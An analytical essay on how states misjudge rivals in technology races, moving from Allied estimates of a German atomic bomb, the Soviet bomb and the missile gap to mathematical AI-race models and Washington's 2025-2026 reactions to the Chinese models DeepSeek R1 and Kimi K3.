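In 1942 Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen, and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist working on reactors in Chicago, tried to work out when Germany might have a bomb. They knew almost nothing about the German project, so they took the American schedule and moved it forward by Germany's supposed head start. This led them to expect German production, or even German bombs, by about the summer of 1943. Their method was

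German date = American date − head start.

American officials estimated when Germany would have a bomb by subtracting a guessed German lead from their own schedule. The only fact about Germany in this calculation was its early start, so when the American schedule slipped, the estimated German date slipped too. In June 1942 Compton feared German bombs in 1943. By December the expected date for American bombs had slipped to 1945, and Bush's guess at the German lead put German bombs in 1944. The estimated German date had moved back by about a year in six months, although Washington had almost no new information about Germany.

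Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the assumption that a rival is doing what one would do, or has done, oneself. It isn't always a mistake. Physics set the same minimum requirements for everybody, so American experience was a reasonable guide to how long Germany would need if it made a similar effort. But the Americans could not tell from their own experience whether Germany was making that effort, and a projection from the American timetable did not account for Germany's decision not to make it.

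### How a strong belief survives contrary evidence

Someone who reasons correctly can still hold a firm belief after seeing a good deal of contrary evidence. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that Germany has a serious bomb programme, or odds of 19 to 1. A report arrives that is five times as likely if there is no such programme. The odds fall to 3.8 to 1, so the analyst is still 79% sure. A second independent report of the same quality lowers that to 43%, and a third to 13%. A colleague who started at 50% would be at 17% after the first report. For a while the two could read the same file, both reason correctly, and disagree about whether there was a race.

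If an analyst explains away each reassuring report, as the Americans did when they took openly published German journals for a trick, the analyst's estimate stays at 95% however many reports arrive. The private letters from Strasbourg were harder to dismiss.

A government may also be right to race against a rival that probably doesn't exist. If the harm to the Allies from a German monopoly on the bomb would have been fifty times the cost of their own project, and the project would have prevented that harm, the project was worth having if the chance of that monopoly was above one in fifty. The British view in 1943 that a German bomb was unlikely would not have been reason enough to stop it. Evidence can change such a decision only by making the danger very improbable, which is much harder than making it doubtful. General Groves did not relax until his officers had found the missing uranium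 ore.

### The Soviet surprise

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. It expected no Soviet bomb before 1953, eight years after the first American one, but the Soviet Union needed only four years. Houghton blames much of this on the fact that, after the victory over Germany, the United States dismantled most of the trained organisation that had just judged a foreign nuclear programme correctly. Scientific and intelligence leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to rebuild it before the Soviet Union could have a bomb.

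Several agencies then collected information about the Soviet nuclear program piecemeal, and analysts filled the gaps with guesses. Houghton writes that in many cases they based their estimates solely on the American and German experience. The estimates were reassuring, so policymakers saw no urgent need for better intelligence, and the next estimates did not improve.

Mirror-imaging can make a rival look too slow as well as too fast. The Americans used their own timetable to estimate both German and Soviet progress. They subtracted a head start for Germany because they revered its physicists, and added a delay for the Soviet Union because they thought its uranium supplies were poor. They based both adjustments on little knowledge of the rival's work.

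The complacency slowed the race only briefly. Four months after the United States discovered the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. If the American government had followed Soviet progress closely, it would have been less complacent in 1947, and the test might not have alarmed it as much two years later.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear weapon to another continent. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959.

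Satellite photographs ended this belief in 1961. The United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000, so they built at least 95% of that force after learning they were ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to argue that secrecy helped cause a dangerous build-up, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Judging by their figures, this seems only partly right. Fear of a gap helps explain why the Americans started so fast, but it can't explain why they kept building after 1961. By then the programme had factories, contracts and supporters. A photograph of four missiles also did not show how many the Soviet Union would have in 1965, and a government that discovers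 it is ahead may want to stay ahead.

The photographs also contained evidence of Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union had tested its missile in 1957 and could have built many more in the years when a surprise attack would have been most effective, but it chose not to. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, thought this choice undermined the whole picture of a Soviet Union bent on conquest. American policy responded much more to the number of Soviet missiles than to the decision not to build more.

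### The Manhattan Project after Alsos

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Samuel Goudsmit concluded in November 1944, from papers found in Strasbourg, that Germany had no bomb. Oak Ridge and Hanford were already running, and the first American bombs were less than a year away. The project's purpose had also changed. Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual shift from deterring an enemy's bomb to striking first, and from Germany to Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Bush had told Roosevelt in 1942 that the United States would need atomic power after the war, whatever Germany did.

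Some scientists did act on the news. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when he learned that there was no German bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Wellerstein points out that the project's goals had changed, so the petition was not a change of heart. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would not have lifted a finger for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

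The timing of the evidence mattered a great deal. In December 1942 Roosevelt had not yet approved most of the money, and good evidence of German inactivity might have led him to approve less. When that evidence arrived two years later, the plants had been built and the government had found other uses for what they made.

### A race in which knowing more is dangerous

These cases show that good information can come too late or change too little. Some theorists argue that it can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, in which taking precautions slows a team down.

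Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

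Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The result is clearest for two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

Suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/2, and each extra win is worth *s*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. It gains *sε*/2 and loses *ε*/2, so lowering safety never leaves it better off. Both teams choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

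If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2. A weak team takes large risks because it can win only if the other team is even weaker. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, *Δ*, matters. The leader can afford a safety level equal to *Δ*, because a follower with no precautions at all would then only draw level. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. If it is tiny, the leader drops nearly all precautions. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and averaging over them gives

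risk = ∫₀¹ (1 − *Δ*)(2 − *Δ*)/2 d*Δ* = 5/12 ≈ 42%.

The table adds a second case, calculated from the paper's general formulas, in which the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than ability.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
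| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Learning about a rival raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second. In both cases, teams are safest when they know nothing about their rivals or themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to this state in 2013, when researchers had little idea how hard their goal was or which approach would reach it. AI companies know far more about their own position today, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows.

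The result depends on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Only the winner's precautions matter, every precaution slows a team down, and no team can leave the race or make an agreement. Each team also knows that the others are competing. That last assumption rules out the mistake the Allies made in the 1940s, when they believed they were racing a rival that had hardly entered the race. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of learning that there is no real competitor.

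### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but let the weaker side win sometimes. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

P(1 wins) = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

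Public information now has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, the second effect is stronger only when *m* is above about 6. That threshold is high, because at *m* = 6 a state that dropped all its precautions would win more than 99% of the time against an equally capable rival that kept all of its own. Public information is therefore safer even in many races where cutting corners greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

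Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race to build the bomb had become more decisive, and therefore more dangerous, by 1942. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much an extra million dollars would help. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American government was ready to spend heavily.

Their best example of a harmful revelation is Sputnik. President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite. After the Soviet Union publicly launched one, he gave the American programme priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Their choice of cases is not entirely convincing, though. They offer South Africa's secret nuclear weapons as a case where secrecy kept a small gap from becoming a race, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

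A wide gap may not calm rivals either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy technologies before making them safe, finds that the laggard holds back if it is weak or only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a bigger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A laggard that dreads its rival's victory has a reason to take risks, and learning how far behind it is could make it take them sooner.

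Under the theory, whether AI companies should publish or hide their progress depends on how decisive a small lead would be. The best evidence puts the two sides' released models four to eight months apart, which is fairly close. If AI is a long commercial contest with many winners, a lead of a few months is not very decisive and the companies should be safer knowing where they stand, but that knowledge could be dangerous if the first developer to automate AI research would pull away from everyone else. Nobody knows which of these is right, and a company that believes the second will act on it even if it is wrong.

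### When a state can stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that can choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or follow a safer policy. The outcome depends on the gap between the states and the risk of catastrophe, and a state may consider a catastrophe worse than losing to its rival. Under some conditions, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race on while it waits. Being able to see what the rival is doing could then make a pause possible. When the danger is great enough, a state prefers to stop even if its rival continues, so it has little need to watch the rival.

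Under a pause, a state mainly needs to know whether its rival is still running forbidden training. The rival's exact ability matters less than it does in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control mostly fails because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to threaten security. The paper is hopeful about AI because states could keep the data centres that train the most advanced models separate from those the military uses, so inspectors of the first would learn little about the second. It also argues that an agreement would be valuable enough for states to accept some leaks. This is plausible, but it assumes that governments already fear the technology about as much as they fear each other.

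Role-playing exercises suggest that rivals might try theft first. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves in all its games. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence of how often states would steal. It does suggest that secrecy would not keep a race in the private-information condition for long. One side might secretly learn a great deal about the other, which none of the three information levels covers.

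### Washington's reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The reaction to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, gives some idea of the effect of a rival's visible progress. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in late 2022 some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. R1 cost less than similar American models and showed that the lead was much smaller. Stock markets fell around the world, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

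Over the following year, officials discussed several ways of keeping Chinese models out of American companies. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department circulated draft rules on supply chains and considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches, and security agencies considered issuing a warning. R1 had probably encouraged these plans, but officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all of them.

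Kimi K3 changed opinion faster. On 15 July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a conference that the United States was six to nine months ahead on average. Moonshot announced K3 the next day. Within a week, Chow reported that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington. The joint British and American tests then found K3 well behind in hacking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes that K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on one company's index.

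Part of this swing was real, since K3 did narrow the release gap. But Moonshot must have had a nearly finished K3 while Chhabra was speaking. Washington could see more of China's ability on 16 July, but the ability itself had not jumped overnight.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the release sent the debate over restrictions "into overdrive". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that copied American models on an industrial scale. But the administration defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August it left open-weight models out of its new voluntary testing framework. CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes American policy as whiplash between strong export controls and the fear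 that protectionism would help China catch up.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October there was still no ban and no listing. Congress had a bill to keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of the federal government, and a defence bill with similar limits for the Pentagon, but neither was law. Anthropic had gone further. It restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, introduced a system to detect bulk copying, and said it had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. A visible Chinese success had led an American company to show its rivals less, which agrees with the warning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

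American policy was already hardening before K3's release. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) shows that Congress was by then working on tighter export controls. Not everyone in the debate was mainly worried about China. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. People could read the same model as evidence of a foreign threat or of healthy competition, depending on their commercial interests.

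Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 26 September the two governments also announced a dialogue on superintelligence, which was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the accompanying safety channel. K3 may have helped, since a government has less reason to negotiate with a rival three years behind. But the two presidents had many other matters to discuss, and no public evidence links the agreement to any one model.

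So the releases did not calm Washington, but they sped up the discussion of restrictions much more than the restrictions themselves. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu are about the precautions that developers take, not government restrictions, and there is little sign that K3 started a race to the bottom in those precautions. Two months after K3, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly in alignment tests. One decision by one company is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a close rival forces everyone to drop their standards at once.

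American releases cause alarm in China too. ABC News reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Chinese leaders have called for faster development, greater self-reliance and control of the risks. Each government can therefore point to the other's published successes as a reason to hurry.

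### Whether AI could have a phantom race

A phantom race is one against a rival that is not competing, as Germany was not. The argument that AI's visibility makes such a race unlikely starts with the products, which independent evaluators can use to measure the American lead without trusting either side. Chhabra said "we actually do have a pretty good handle" on that lead. Evaluators also correct mistakes quickly. The British and American institutes published their results on K3 a week after its launch, whereas Washington took almost two years to correct Bush's December 1942 estimate. So nobody can now believe in a leading Chinese AI industry that does not exist.

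Chhabra, however, wanted the United States to extend its lead rather than slow the race. He said the lead might have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. His confidence in the measurements may be justified, and if it is, his case shows that a person can see a rival fairly well and still want to go faster.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute was much less confident after K3 came out. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he told Chow. One reason, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, is that AI research has become much more secretive, so people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed picture. The paper recommends that governments employ technical staff who can judge for themselves instead of relying on the companies.

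The more serious doubt is about what China is racing for. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that China's strategy differs from a computing-power race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about that goal, but Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If Brookings is right, American officials could measure every Chinese model correctly and still be wrong about whether China is in the race they most fear. A good programming model is useful both to an ordinary software business and to a developer trying to automate AI research, so, like heavy water during the war, it is an ambiguous sign of intentions.

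If American developers mistook a Chinese company that was following them for a government-backed effort to get ahead, their mistake would be narrower than the one the Allies made. They would be wrong about China's aim but right that they had competition, because a company six months behind could reach a dangerous ability by following the Americans, even if its government had never set out to get there first. But they might accept risks that only a government-backed effort to get ahead could justify.

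Spending and computing sites are the best available evidence of whether China is sprinting, since a sprint would need enormous numbers of chips controlled by a few organizations. What outsiders can see does not look like a sprint, because even the largest known sites in China are far smaller than Colossus 2. Someone already convinced of a Chinese sprint can reply that the chips are abroad or hidden. Unlike the theory that German journals were a trick, this reply has some factual support, because Chinese developers rent a great deal of foreign computing power.
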